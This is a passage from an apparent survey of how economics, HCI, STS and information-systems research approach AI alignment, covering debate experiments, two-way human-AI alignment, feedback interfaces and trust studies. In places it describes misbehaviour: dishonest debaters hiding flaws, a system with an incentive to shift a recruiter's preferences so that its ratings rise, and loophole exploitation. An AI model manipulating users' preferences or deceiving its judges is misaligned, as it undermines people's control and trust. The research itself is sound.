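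Suppose the straight path saves $2 worth of time, and the robot counts condemnation as a $50 loss. If it predicts a 90 percent chance of condemnation, the straight path is worth 2 − 0.9 × 50 = −43 dollars, so the robot goes around the vase. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, the chance might fall to 2 percent. The straight path would then be worth 2 − 0.02 × 50 = 1 dollar, so the robot would take it, while a fixed rule against disturbing the surroundings would wrongly send it around the vase.

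Learning norms in this way differs from learning preferences, because norms emerge from how group members respond to one another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offered the idea as a conjecture and did not test it. Alignment researchers still cite the contract argument, for example in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025).

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, asked whether economics could also learn from AI. A company that maximizes profit under explicit rules tends to end up at the edge of what the law allows, so small mistakes in the law can lead to serious harm. Deep learning had succeeded at tasks that nobody could reduce to a short list of rules. LaCroix and Bengio inferred that governments should regulate companies more through broad principles, which people can interpret, and less through detailed rules. They conceded that their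 mathematical argument that companies end up at the edge holds for linear problems but not for all others. Their advice to governments rests on the analogy with deep learning.

### An invitation to social scientists

A machine that learns what people want depends on the answers they give it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both at OpenAI, argued that machine-learning researchers knew too little about how reliable those answers would be. They expected the answers to depend on how the question was asked. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the paper, under the same title, gave the example that people may judge an action differently if the question includes the word "morally".

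Irving and Askell focused on a training method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. If one system recommends a vacation in Bali, the other can object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The systems can thus raise points the judge hadn't considered. The hope is that lying is a losing strategy because an honest opponent can expose it. But debate could also worsen a judge's prejudices if the arguments that appeal to them win. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would work for judges above some level of ability and fail for those below it, but they did not know which group most people belonged to.

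AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played all three parts. They adapted this from HCI's "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the computer. In an early trial, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge couldn't see. One of them lied about the animal, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won, but the result was hard to interpret because a judge could expose the liar by giving both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. That is difficult for a human liar but might not be for a machine.

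A debate about theoretical computer science went worse. The layperson present misunderstood the question and so believed the liar. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest side. These trials were too small and informal to show that debate works, and Irving and Askell used them to explain why they needed people who knew how to design experiments.

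Irving and Askell also suggested an experiment on hiring. In an earlier study, employers received about 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded white or African American, and the name significantly changed the chance of a response. Irving and Askell wondered whether judges would discriminate less if a debater could point out that an argument against an applicant rested on the name.

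OpenAI set out to hire social scientists full time, and its researchers helped organize a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. One OpenAI team ran human debates in the second half of 2019. The team included Irving and Long Ouyang, later the first author of the InstructGPT paper. According to *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, the team originally planned to show debates to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy statistically, but worried that these workers rushed through the tasks. The debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

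The team therefore moved most of the testing in-house and concentrated on improving the rules. It wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes. The debates used physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters evaded questions or changed what they claimed to have meant. One new rule let a debater question separate "copies" of the opponent, who couldn't confer, and quote any contradiction to the judge. One way to imitate the copies was to use teams of two people. The rule seemed to help, but a dishonest debater could still hide a flaw in an argument too large for either side to understand.

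Later experiments were more encouraging. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, experimenters hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories the judges had not read. Judges did significantly better with debates than with a one-sided alternative called consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The experiment covered only one kind of task.

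The invitation led to experiments, but on a narrow set of questions. Irving and Askell named psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, neuroscience and law among the fields they wanted. They did not list IS, management research or STS, and they mentioned HCI only as the source of a technique. They mainly wanted to know how well people judge arguments. They also chose to discuss alignment with only one person's values, because they considered this hard enough already, and so set aside the question of what to do when people disagree.

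### Hard choices and the politics of safety

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) focused on disagreement in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to bring into AI safety an argument that STS scholars had made for four decades, that every technology is political and that the people it affects need a continuing say in it. They had some connection to the field, since Gilbert belonged to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as did Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. They saw the contract argument and the call for social scientists as signs that safety researchers had recognized the limits of technical methods, but thought both still relied too heavily on learning a reward function.

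Dobbe and colleagues used the case of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs, and it falsely matched 28 of them. People of color made up a disproportionate 40 percent of the false matches. The ACLU concluded that the software was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match, lower than the company recommended for high-risk tasks. Dobbe and colleagues argued that the two sides meant different things by safety. Amazon meant safety in the uses it had agreed on with its customers, while the ACLU meant safety for anyone the police might misidentify. A more accurate model would not settle which meaning should take priority.

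A revised version, by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), turned this into a general criticism of value alignment. They distinguished normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn features of its environment that it needs to behave well, from normative indeterminacy, where the system has nothing settled to learn because people have not agreed on a standard. Russell's proposal to learn people's preferences from their behavior addresses uncertainty but not indeterminacy. They drew on research in HCI and participatory design, where designers had found that "values emerge, whether you look for them or not".

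This criticism only partly applies to the contract argument, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not reduce norms to preferences, and they expected courts and similar institutions to resolve ambiguous cases. But a robot can't predict a community's verdict on something the community is still arguing about. For example, a handful of American cities had banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, while other places had not.

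Dobbe and colleagues took the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options differ in kind but matter about as much as each other, and neither is better. The hiring company might have to choose between a model that predicts performance more accurately and one whose decisions it can explain to rejected applicants. Better measurement doesn't settle such a choice, so someone has to decide what to stand for. Chang wrote about individuals. In AI development the choice involves groups with different interests and unequal power, so Dobbe and colleagues regarded it as political. They identified four activities in which such choices arise:

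| Activity | Hard choice | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification: deciding what the system is for | include enough people, or reach a workable decision | applicants and recruiters have a say, but the company must eventually settle the requirements |
| Featurization: deciding what the model can represent | leave out something important, or represent something badly | gaps in employment may indicate experience, but may also penalize parents |
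| Optimization: setting and checking the objective | check the system against its specification, or check how it behaves in use | the model predicts past ratings well, but applicants learn to write résumés for it |
| Integration: putting the system to use | let people leave (exit), or let them change it (voice) | applicants can ask for a human reviewer, or challenge the criteria |

For each activity, developers should make commitments to the people affected about how they intend the system to operate. In the first, they commit to letting those people help determine the specification instead of just accepting it. In the second, they rule out features that are technically useful but inappropriate in the setting, and keep open the option of not building the system if disagreement persists. During optimization, they agree on tests that reflect the concerns of the people affected as well as average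 accuracy. Once the system is in use, they maintain channels for complaints and proposals and report publicly on what they change. With Rekognition, for example, Amazon could let vulnerable groups opt out of public uses, or require its customers to pass on the terms of use to everyone whose data they process.

The four activities form a cycle because developers are supposed to return to earlier decisions when someone objects. Dissent is useful because it can reveal choices the developers didn't know they had made. But the framework gives little guidance on how to weigh conflicting objections or when to stop deliberating. It also depends on companies sharing control, which Dobbe and colleagues argued would require democratic oversight with enough power to make companies respond. They presented the framework as a conceptual starting point and did not test it on a system under development.

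### Information systems in 2021

Of these fields, IS had the vocabulary closest to that of AI alignment, but its scholars had done little with the connection. In *Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment Principles*, Han and Nikou (2021) looked for their discipline's contributions in the "basket of 8", a standard list of top IS journals, and in five journals on AI in IS. They searched for original studies in English, published between 2000 and 2020, that matched terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "AI" combined with "human value" and its variants.

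The search returned 327 articles. Han and Nikou removed 302 that were duplicates or did not meet their criteria, most often because the articles did not discuss AI mainly in connection with human values or because they focused on ethics. They read the remaining 25 in full and found that none approached AI and human values as they did.

Most of the 25 dealt with technical problems, such as detecting credit card fraud, but a few came closer to alignment. A 2003 article on software that schedules meetings argued that such agents can interfere with people's ability to decide how much control to keep. One exception that was recognizably about alignment was a 2017 article by Igor Aleksander, which warned that AI could seriously threaten humanity if algorithms followed only pragmatic efficiency and not a broader set of values.

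The search was too narrow to show that IS scholars had ignored the underlying problem. An article about misspecified objectives or users' preferences would not match unless it also mentioned human values. Han and Nikou also left out ethical concerns, which they considered significant but outside their focus, so a study of whether hiring software treats applicants fairly could be missed by the search or excluded afterwards. The review supports the narrower claim that leading IS journals had barely discussed AI alignment under the name of human values.

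Han and Nikou adapted their account of alignment from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell's third principle, as Dobbe and colleagues quote it, is that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. In Han and Nikou's version, people must also learn to be better, because AI systems will learn from what people do. This moves part of the task from the machine's designers to its users. Han and Nikou wanted IS researchers to study what human values are, which ones matter when people design and use AI, and how to rank them for different groups and cultures. They called these suggestions tentative.

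Leading IS journals focused more on how organizations could use AI. *MIS Quarterly Executive*, a journal aimed at managers, published a *Special Issue Editorial* (2020) that described AI as the most important disruptive technology for large organizations, though still at an early stage there and largely absent from smaller ones. In *MIS Quarterly*, Berente, Gu and colleagues (2021) introduced a special issue with *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, which organized the decisions managers have to make about AI around autonomy, learning and inscrutability. The hiring company, for example, would have to decide whether the model may reject applicants without human approval, whether it should learn from new data, and what to do if recruiters can't understand its rankings.

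These decisions affect how easily a company can notice and correct a misaligned model. But managers could handle all three well and still have a model whose objective is to copy past recruiters. IS scholars were also studying such systems directly, and the same issue of MIS Quarterly included an ethnography of people developing AI for hiring.

Another 2021 MIS Quarterly article, by Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping, was about delegation between people and AI systems. For instance, a recruiter might delegate the first ranking of applicants to a model, and the model might hand difficult cases back. Delegation is also the subject of agency theory, so it gave IS scholars a way to approach AI alignment without starting from human values.

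## Human-computer interaction since 2022 and two-way alignment

RLHF aligns a model before the public uses it. Once millions of people could use ChatGPT and similar systems, HCI researchers began to study alignment as something that people and systems also have to work out during use. Some argued that people and AI must adapt to each other, which they called bidirectional human-AI alignment.

### Alignment during use

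*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers that first appeared in 2023, starts from a change in how people operate computers. In a conventional program, the user picks operations, such as deleting a word or drawing a line, and the program carries them out. With a language model or an image generator, the user describes an outcome and the system works out how to produce it. A recruiter whose old software could only filter by degree and years of experience can now type "find applicants who stay calm with angry customers". But the recruiter doesn't know how the system interpreted "calm", how it searched, or whether the people it listed fit the description.

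Terry and colleagues split the interaction into three steps and defined a form of alignment for each:

- Specification alignment is agreement on what the AI should do. A user who types "Write a TODO app" hasn't mentioned a programming language or any features. A coding assistant can reply with its interpretation, such as an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items, and the user can then correct it.
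- Process alignment is agreement on how the AI should do it. PromptPaint, a research system that generates images from text, lets the user swap one prompt for another partway through, so that the first prompt guides the early stages of the image and the second guides the rest.
- Evaluation alignment means helping the user check and understand the result. A coding assistant can add comments to its code, or run the program in an isolated test environment so that the user can see whether it works.

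Each form has a matching gulf, in Donald Norman's sense of a gap between a person and a computer. The specification and process gulfs together replace Norman's gulf of execution, and a "validation gulf" replaces his gulf of evaluation. Norman thought good design could bridge his gulfs, but Terry and colleagues suspected that nobody could completely close theirs for a sufficiently advanced system. Such a system may have too many abilities to explain to its users, even experts can't fully interpret a neural network's calculations, and users may be unable to verify work that exceeds their own expertise.

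Designers can still narrow the gulfs. In a system by Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues, a user asks a question about a spreadsheet and a model writes code to answer it. The system then translates the code into a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the list, and the system generates new code from it. Participants in Liu's user study found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code. Terry and colleagues called such a list a surrogate process, because the user controls a simplified stand-in for the real process. They ran no experiment, and mainly showed that their three categories could describe existing products and suggest improvements.

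They did not think people and AI should agree on everything before the AI acts. A programmer can ignore a bad code suggestion, so it may be quicker to generate one and correct it. If an action is costly, unsafe or irreversible, the user should check the system's interpretation first. The hiring company could let its software draft a shortlist from a vague request, but should not let it send rejection letters based on that request.

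This account of alignment is narrower than most in machine learning. Terry and colleagues considered a user who wants to accomplish a specific task, and set aside deceptive AI and systems that exploit loopholes in their objectives. A recruiter could achieve all three forms of alignment with software that unfairly excludes parents, because the applicants take no part in the interaction. In value sensitive design, these applicants would count as indirect stakeholders. Terry and colleagues also connected the fields by suggesting that debate between AI systems, a technique safety researchers had developed for training, could help ordinary users judge answers.

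### A review of 411 papers

Specification alignment can also involve correcting the user's understanding of what the system can do. For example, if someone asks for code in a programming language that the model has never learned, the system can indicate this. Terry and colleagues called this bidirectional alignment, a term they took from the 2024 review by Shen and colleagues. Michael Terry and Meredith Ringel Morris worked on both papers.

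Shen and colleagues started with 34,213 papers, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024 and mainly from conferences in HCI, machine learning and natural language processing. Filtering titles and abstracts by keyword reduced these to 2,136. The reviewers then excluded most work on images, speech, games and physical robots. They kept 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how to build human values into AI or how to design interfaces for working with it.

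Hua Shen, who led the project, annotated all 411 papers after reading their abstracts and introductions. Twelve colleagues, split into an HCI team and a joint NLP and machine-learning team, divided the same papers among themselves, so two people coded each one. The group built its framework from these notes, then coded every paper again for the parts of the framework it addressed. The two coders agreed 78 percent of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how common each code was. If two people each assigned a code to a random tenth of the papers, they would agree on 82 percent of them on average (0.1² + 0.9²).

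The framework has two directions, each with two research questions:

| Direction | Research question | Examples of work that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Align AI to humans | Which human values have researchers studied, and how do people specify them? | ratings, written principles, conversations, sketches |
| Align AI to humans | How can developers build those values into AI? | training on human judgments, customizing a model for a group, testing |
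| Align humans to AI | How might people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI? | AI literacy courses, explanations, research on trust, audits |
| Align humans to AI | How do people and society change their behavior in response to AI? | working with AI assistants, effects on creativity and jobs, regulation |

The two directions roughly follow the boundary between the disciplines. Shen and colleagues described the first as the perspective of machine learning and NLP, and the second as that of HCI and the social sciences.

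To compare the values that researchers had studied, the review used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which groups values such as security, achievement and benevolence into four broad types. The review added a fifth type for what people want from AI as a tool, such as ease of use, and its final list had 69 values. Most of the research dealt with capability, meaning how effective or efficient a system is, and some dealt with values such as fairness, honesty and privacy. No paper in the review examined loyalty, humility, family security, a sense of belonging or protection of the environment.

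These gaps depend partly on how the reviewers searched and labeled. For example, they marked health as unstudied but elsewhere cited a paper on mental health. Research on AI and the environment could easily have appeared at conferences they didn't search. A gap is not always a reason for more research. Obedience and social power were also listed as unstudied, and Shen and colleagues themselves gave the pursuit of power as an example of a value that people may not want an AI system to have.

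The disciplines also collected different kinds of feedback. Researchers in machine learning and NLP mostly used ratings, rankings and written language, which they turned into training data. HCI researchers used a wider range of signals, including sketches and location data, and analyzed them to understand how people behave. They seldom studied ratings and rankings, although developers relied on them to train models. For example, a ranking of two résumés records only which one a recruiter preferred, while a circle drawn around a line in the résumé could show what made the difference.

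Shen and colleagues recommended that each side use the other's methods. In 2025 they published a version of the review, *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In it, they called on researchers to define "alignment" explicitly and to account for how people and AI change each other over time.

### Aligning people to AI

The proposal to align humans to AI addresses a real problem, because the result of using an AI system depends on the user as well as the model. Suppose the hiring model judges 90 percent of ordinary applications correctly but only 50 percent of those from people changing careers, who make up a fifth of all applicants. A recruiter working alone gets 75 percent right in both groups. The company could then expect these results:

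- The recruiter ignores the model: 75 percent correct.
- The recruiter always follows the model: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent correct.
- The recruiter follows the model except on career changers: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87 percent correct.

Shen and colleagues gave two examples of research on how people and AI affect each other. In one, explanations of AI decisions that developers considered effective did not help people find the AI's errors. In the other, an AI writing assistant changed how people wrote and how they thought about writing, which created new requirements for the next generation of assistants.

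Much of this research already existed under other names. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, which Saleema Amershi and colleagues presented at CHI in 2019, advised designers to make clear what an AI system can do and how well it can do it. HCI researchers had also studied whether people trust automated systems too much or too little. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), an HCI paper on refining the instructions given to language models, groups explanations that calibrate trust, efforts to reduce overreliance and research on users' mental models under "bidirectional alignment". Shen and colleagues' search terms included "trust", "explain" and "collaboration" as well as "alignment". They could organize this literature around alignment, but their review doesn't show that the researchers who wrote it saw it that way.

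The framework's more original claim is that the two directions form a loop. People change as they use AI, so the target of alignment changes too. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* discusses a small-scale example called criteria drift, in which people revise their standards for a good answer as they read a model's answers.

A tutorial at NeurIPS in December 2025 by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Alignment*, presented a mathematical version of the problem from a 2024 machine-learning paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues made the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, so that it becomes

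r_θ(s, a)

where s is the state and a is the action. The system's actions can change θ. Suppose a recruiter would rate a shortlist 4 out of 10 today but, after a year of seeing similar lists, would rate it 8. A system that maximizes the later rating has an incentive to change the recruiter's taste instead of improving the list. A system that keeps to today's rating would ignore anything the recruiter has genuinely learned. Deciding which preferences should count is a problem that research on trust or AI literacy doesn't settle. It is also where the evidence was thinnest, since Shen and colleagues found that research had largely neglected the long-term effects of AI on behavior and relationships.

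One objection to the proposal is that it moves work from developers to users. In the hiring example, the company's developers could also reach 87 percent by improving the model until it judged 75 percent of career changers correctly. Training the recruiters instead produces the same number of good decisions, but they then have to remember, under time pressure, when to ignore the software. The company could call either approach alignment. If the software removes career changers before any recruiter sees them, training the recruiters doesn't help those applicants.

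In Shen and colleagues' definition, adaptation is only one part of the second direction, aligning humans to AI, which "supports humans in understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI ...". Much of what they recommended would be work for developers, such as building interfaces that let people ask for a step-by-step justification, tools for checking whether an answer is true, and controls for stopping a system. They presented the two-way view as a way to give people more agency, because people could identify and prevent risky behavior once a system is in use. By 2025 they wrote of aligning humans "with" AI rather than "to" AI.

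This shows that they did not intend to make people submit to machines, but it doesn't settle who should change when a person and a system disagree. Shen and colleagues asked for equal emphasis on both directions, yet critiquing a system and adapting to it can require a recruiter to do opposite things. Teaching people about a system's limits is easiest to defend when developers can't remove those limits, or when users need the knowledge to challenge the system, and harder to defend as a substitute for a repair developers could make.

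*Co-Alignment* (2025) tested mutual adaptation in an experiment. In its method, both partners in a task adjust to each other, within a limit on how far their behavior may shift. The limit uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For example, if someone chooses each of two options half the time and later chooses the first 80 percent of the time, the divergence is

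0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

A budget of 0.1 would rule this out, but would allow a shift to about 72 percent.

The researchers reported that the partners worked together 46 percent better and were 23 percent more robust under conditions unlike those in training. Signals that the partners developed themselves outperformed hand-designed ones by 84 percent. But the "humans" in the experiment were surrogates that exchanged a limited set of discrete messages with the AI, so these figures do not measure how people would respond. The method also limits only the size of a change, so a shift from 50 to 80 percent counts the same toward the limit as a shift from 50 to 20, whichever is better for the person. The researchers acknowledged that their method raises ethical questions about AI systems that shape human behavior, and that a technical limit cannot determine how much influence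 is appropriate.

### Workshops and a missing voice

Shen and several co-authors also set out to build a research community. They held a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and a special interest group at CHI 2025. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the published summary of the CHI meeting, criticized existing alignment research as static, one-directional and centered on AI.

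*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026) proposed a three-hour workshop for CHI 2026 in Barcelona. It reported that the ICLR workshop had received more than 100 submissions and that the CHI group had drawn over 100 participants and filled its room. More than 250 people had joined an online discussion channel. The organizers planned to cover four themes: which values should guide alignment, how interfaces can help people steer AI, how to evaluate effects on society, and how people and AI change together. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI was both an organizer and one of the two keynote speakers.

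They justified the workshop by pointing to three alignment workshops at machine-learning conferences in 2024, on pluralistic values, human feedback and how models represent information. They wrote that the voice of the HCI community had been "notably absent" from this growing activity. This seems to conflict with the 2024 review, which counted HCI papers on trust, explanation and collaboration as alignment research. Both claims can be true if HCI researchers worked on related problems but seldom took part in discussions that used the word "alignment". The attendance figures show that interest was high in 2025, but not whether machine-learning researchers changed their methods as a result.

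Jury learning, a method that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues presented at CHI in 2022, is HCI research that later entered the alignment literature. Gordon described it in the NeurIPS tutorial as an example of pluralistic alignment, which tries to account for people's different values. Developers of software that detects toxic comments usually ask several people to label each comment and train the software on the majority's answer, so the minority's view disappears. Jury learning instead lets the person using the software choose the makeup of a jury of, say, 12 people, including how many should come from particular groups. A model predicts how each juror would label a comment, repeats this for many juries of the same makeup, and uses the median result.

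When participants in an evaluation chose their own juries, 14 percent of the software's decisions differed from those of a standard model trained on combined labels. Decisions about comments on divisive subjects such as racism or the police were the most likely to change, while those about comments on hugs or weddings were among the least likely. The choice of whose judgment to use therefore makes a practical difference, but the result doesn't show that the changed decisions were better. The jurors' votes are also predictions of how people who have not seen the comment would judge it.

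### Feedback screens, concepts and editors

Some newer HCI work returns to the raters who train AI models. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, a contribution to the 2026 workshop, Shi (2026) argued that researchers had treated the screens on which raters give feedback as a minor technical detail. These screens matter partly because they affect how much data each ranking produces. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36, while a screen with two answers yields one. The 36 comparisons are not independent, because they come from the same person and prompt, and InstructGPT's developers had to change their training procedure to allow for this.

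Shi divided the design of a feedback interface into five stages. The system selects examples of the AI's behavior, turns them into a visual form and displays them interactively. The person then explores and compares the examples, and finally gives feedback. Two systems that Shi helped develop illustrate the model:

- Interactive groupwise comparison is for training simulated agents to move. It arranges many examples of an agent's behavior in a circular chart according to their similarity, and the rater compares whole groups. If a rater prefers a group of five examples to a group of four, the judgment could supply up to 20 pairs, provided that every example in the first group really is better than every example in the second.
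- DxHF is for comparing answers from language models. A second language model breaks each answer into separate factual claims, and the screen links similar claims in the two answers and fades those that are less relevant to the question. Raters can still read the full text.

DxHF could help raters notice a false claim in one answer, but it also makes them depend on another model to extract the claims correctly. Shi's paper presents a framework and case studies, but no new experiment testing whether better interfaces produce better-aligned models.

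Shi also compared six interfaces, three for agents and three for language models. The interfaces differ in how people explore and judge the examples, but the feedback from all six ends up as preferences between pairs. HCI researchers had thus improved how raters reach a judgment, but had not yet given the training algorithm much more information about their reasons. Shi suggested that future interfaces could also collect corrections, demonstrations and descriptions, which is close to what Shen and colleagues had recommended.

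Other researchers have focused on what a user's words mean. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) describe a request to make a science-camp poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The user imagines bold shapes and little text, but the AI produces bright colors and cartoons, which is also a reasonable reading of the request. If the user replies "make it less childish", the AI may change the colors when the real problem was the amount of text, or spoil something the user liked.

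Subramonyam and colleagues called this conceptual misalignment, and represented each side's understanding of the task as a "frame". They listed seven ways in which two frames can differ:

| Part of the frame | What it contains | In the poster example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | features that matter | the AI considers color and imagery but overlooks the amount of text |
| Values | the preferred form of each feature | cartoons or bold shapes |
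| Relations | how features depend on one another | larger type needs different spacing |
| Constraints | what the result must respect | playful pictures must still be scientifically accurate |
| Goals | what to increase or reduce | more playful, easier to read |
| Importance | which considerations come first | readability before novelty |
| Broader framing | what kind of thing it is | a birthday invitation or a museum display for children |

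The AI would show its interpretation, and the user could correct the relevant part instead of trying one prompt after another. The user might add a missing attribute, for example, or tell the AI to think of a museum display. Subramonyam and colleagues called these corrections alignment moves, and a sequence of them an alignment game. The first and last authors developed the framework in more than 200 hours of discussion, comparing it with failures reported in earlier HCI studies. They demonstrated it with worked examples from teaching materials, creative programming and argumentative writing.

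The frame that an AI displays might not be the one that produced its output. Subramonyam and colleagues treated the displayed frame as a working description and did not assume that it reveals the model's internal state. A user could therefore correct the description and still find the same fault in the next poster. The method also concerns only what the user and the AI mean, and the two can agree on an unfair idea of a "good applicant".

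In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) asked professional editors to set the standard for a language model's answers. They worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that wanted to use a model without giving up its editors' control over what readers see. A commercial model is already aligned with its developer's ideas of a good answer. Enni and colleagues criticized the common practice of choosing broad principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and leaving paid raters to interpret them. They argued that this treats values as universal and raters' preferences as the truth about those values.

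Their alternative drew on STS and participatory design, in which a technology's future users help design it. They held two workshops with the encyclopedia's editors. In the first, the editors discussed how AI might affect how the encyclopedia presents knowledge. Before the second, each editor worked alone with text from a language model, and the group then compared their judgments. This exercise was necessary because much of an editor's expertise is tacit. An experienced editor may see at once that a passage is unacceptable but be unable to state the rule in advance. These discussions led to an "editorial standard", a document that sets out what the model's answers should aim for.

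Enni and colleagues distinguished this from collecting preferences, because the editors could examine, dispute and revise the standard, whereas raters usually have no say in how developers use their answers. The editors had to learn how the model worked, but they used that knowledge to change what the system should do, which is relevant to the objection that two-way alignment shifts the burden to users. The model may still not follow the written standard, because language models don't follow explicit rules as conventional software does. The developers therefore have to test the answers, and the editors may have to revise the standard as the system and their own practice change.

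## Information systems since 2022, from user trust to organizational fit

The encyclopedia's editors wanted a model to follow their organization's standards instead of its developer's. IS scholars also approached AI alignment through organizations, but since 2022 they have used the term in at least three senses. It can refer to whose goals an AI system serves, whether its recommendations match what a company says it stands for, or how well the system fits an organization's work, people and equipment. The hiring model could be aligned in any one of these senses but not the others.

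### Whose goals the system serves

People often know more about a company than about its new AI product, so they may judge the product by the company. Researchers call this trust transference. Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024), in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked how it depends on who can direct the system. They treated AI as an agent and not just a tool, as Likoebe Maruping and Aaron Baird had done in their 2021 article on delegation. They ran four randomized experiments on three attributes:

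- Creator-based steerability, the creator's ability to direct the system, strengthened the transfer of trust from the creator to the system.
- User-based steerability, the user's ability to direct it, weakened the transfer.
- Autonomy, the system's ability to act on its own, also weakened it.

When a vendor's reputation has less effect on trust in its software, that trust doesn't always fall. If the vendor of a company's hiring software had a bad reputation, recruiters might trust the software more once they could adjust it themselves, but if they admired the vendor, the same controls could make its reputation add less to their trust.

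An earlier experiment indicates how large such effects can be. Saffarizadeh (2020), in *Conversational AI Agents*, a dissertation supervised by Mark Keil, studied distrust instead of trust. The premise was that an assistant may have divided loyalties. Its restaurant recommendations, for example, could serve the user or the company that built it. Saffarizadeh examined three attributes similar to those in the later experiments but named differently. "Inheritability" meant that the creator could embed its values in the assistant, "trainability" that users could retrain it to behave as they wanted, and "freewill" that it could make autonomous choices based on its own objectives.

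Participants read about NextGen, an invented company, and Amanda, its digital assistant. Some learned that NextGen had harmed its customers in the past, while others read a more reassuring description. They then read a short statement about each attribute, which told them whether Amanda had it. This made 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. Of the 600 people whom Saffarizadeh recruited online, 489 passed the attention checks. They rated statements about whether Amanda would deceive or harm users, and the average of their answers gave a distrust score from 1 to 7. These were the mean scores in the eight versions where Amanda had no free will:

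| Amanda's design | Reputable company | Company with a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the company's values, users can't retrain it | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Carries the company's values, users can retrain it | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Doesn't carry them, users can't retrain it | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Doesn't carry them, users can retrain it | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Each mean comes from 27 to 37 people. NextGen's bad record raised distrust in Amanda by about 3.1 points when the assistant carried the company's values and users couldn't retrain it. The increase was only 0.4 points when Amanda didn't carry them and users could retrain it. Saffarizadeh also fitted a regression to all 16 versions, in which a bad record adds this much distrust:

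1.47 + 1.24I − 0.95T − 0.44F

Here I, T and F equal 1 if Amanda has inheritability, trainability or freewill, and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate for freewill is the least secure, because it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. When Amanda both carried NextGen's values and could learn from users, the effect of the company's record was larger with freewill, not smaller (2.1 points, against 1.3 without it).

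Distrust also affected what people said they would delegate to Amanda, an assistant that nobody had used. It explained about 24 percent of the variation in their willingness to give Amanda critical tasks, such as monitoring their health, but only 5 percent for tasks such as buying groceries.

In 2020 Saffarizadeh described a good match between user and assistant as value congruency. By 2024 Saffarizadeh and colleagues were treating a similar relationship among user, system and creator as a question of AI alignment. They concluded that people who work on alignment should consider whose goals and values a system ought to serve. Because goals and values differ from person to person, they recommended that developers move beyond a "one-size-fits-all" strategy.

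OpenAI used that strategy for InstructGPT, using rankings from a small group of labelers to train one model for many users. Suppose 60 percent of recruiters want brief explanations of a ranking and 40 percent want detailed ones. A model with a single style can satisfy at most 60 percent of them, while a model that each recruiter can adjust could satisfy everyone. But not all differences are matters of taste. A recruiter who can adjust the model could also make it favor graduates of their own university. The triangle leaves out the applicants and the company that buys the software and has to answer for its decisions.

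The experiments also measured trust, which is different from alignment. They show that people care about who controls a system, but a recruiter can trust a model that copies old prejudices and distrust one that doesn't. In 2020 Saffarizadeh advised developers that they could design an assistant to be less dependent on its creator, or simply present it that way, to protect it from bad news about the company. A company with a poor record might therefore win back trust by describing a product differently, without changing the product.

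### What a company says and what its AI does

In *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, Ghasemaghaei (2026) studied what happens when an AI system's recommendation conflicts with its organization's stated policy. Ghasemaghaei calls this inconsistency organizational-AI misalignment, and refers to the policy as "Talk" and the recommendation as "Walk".

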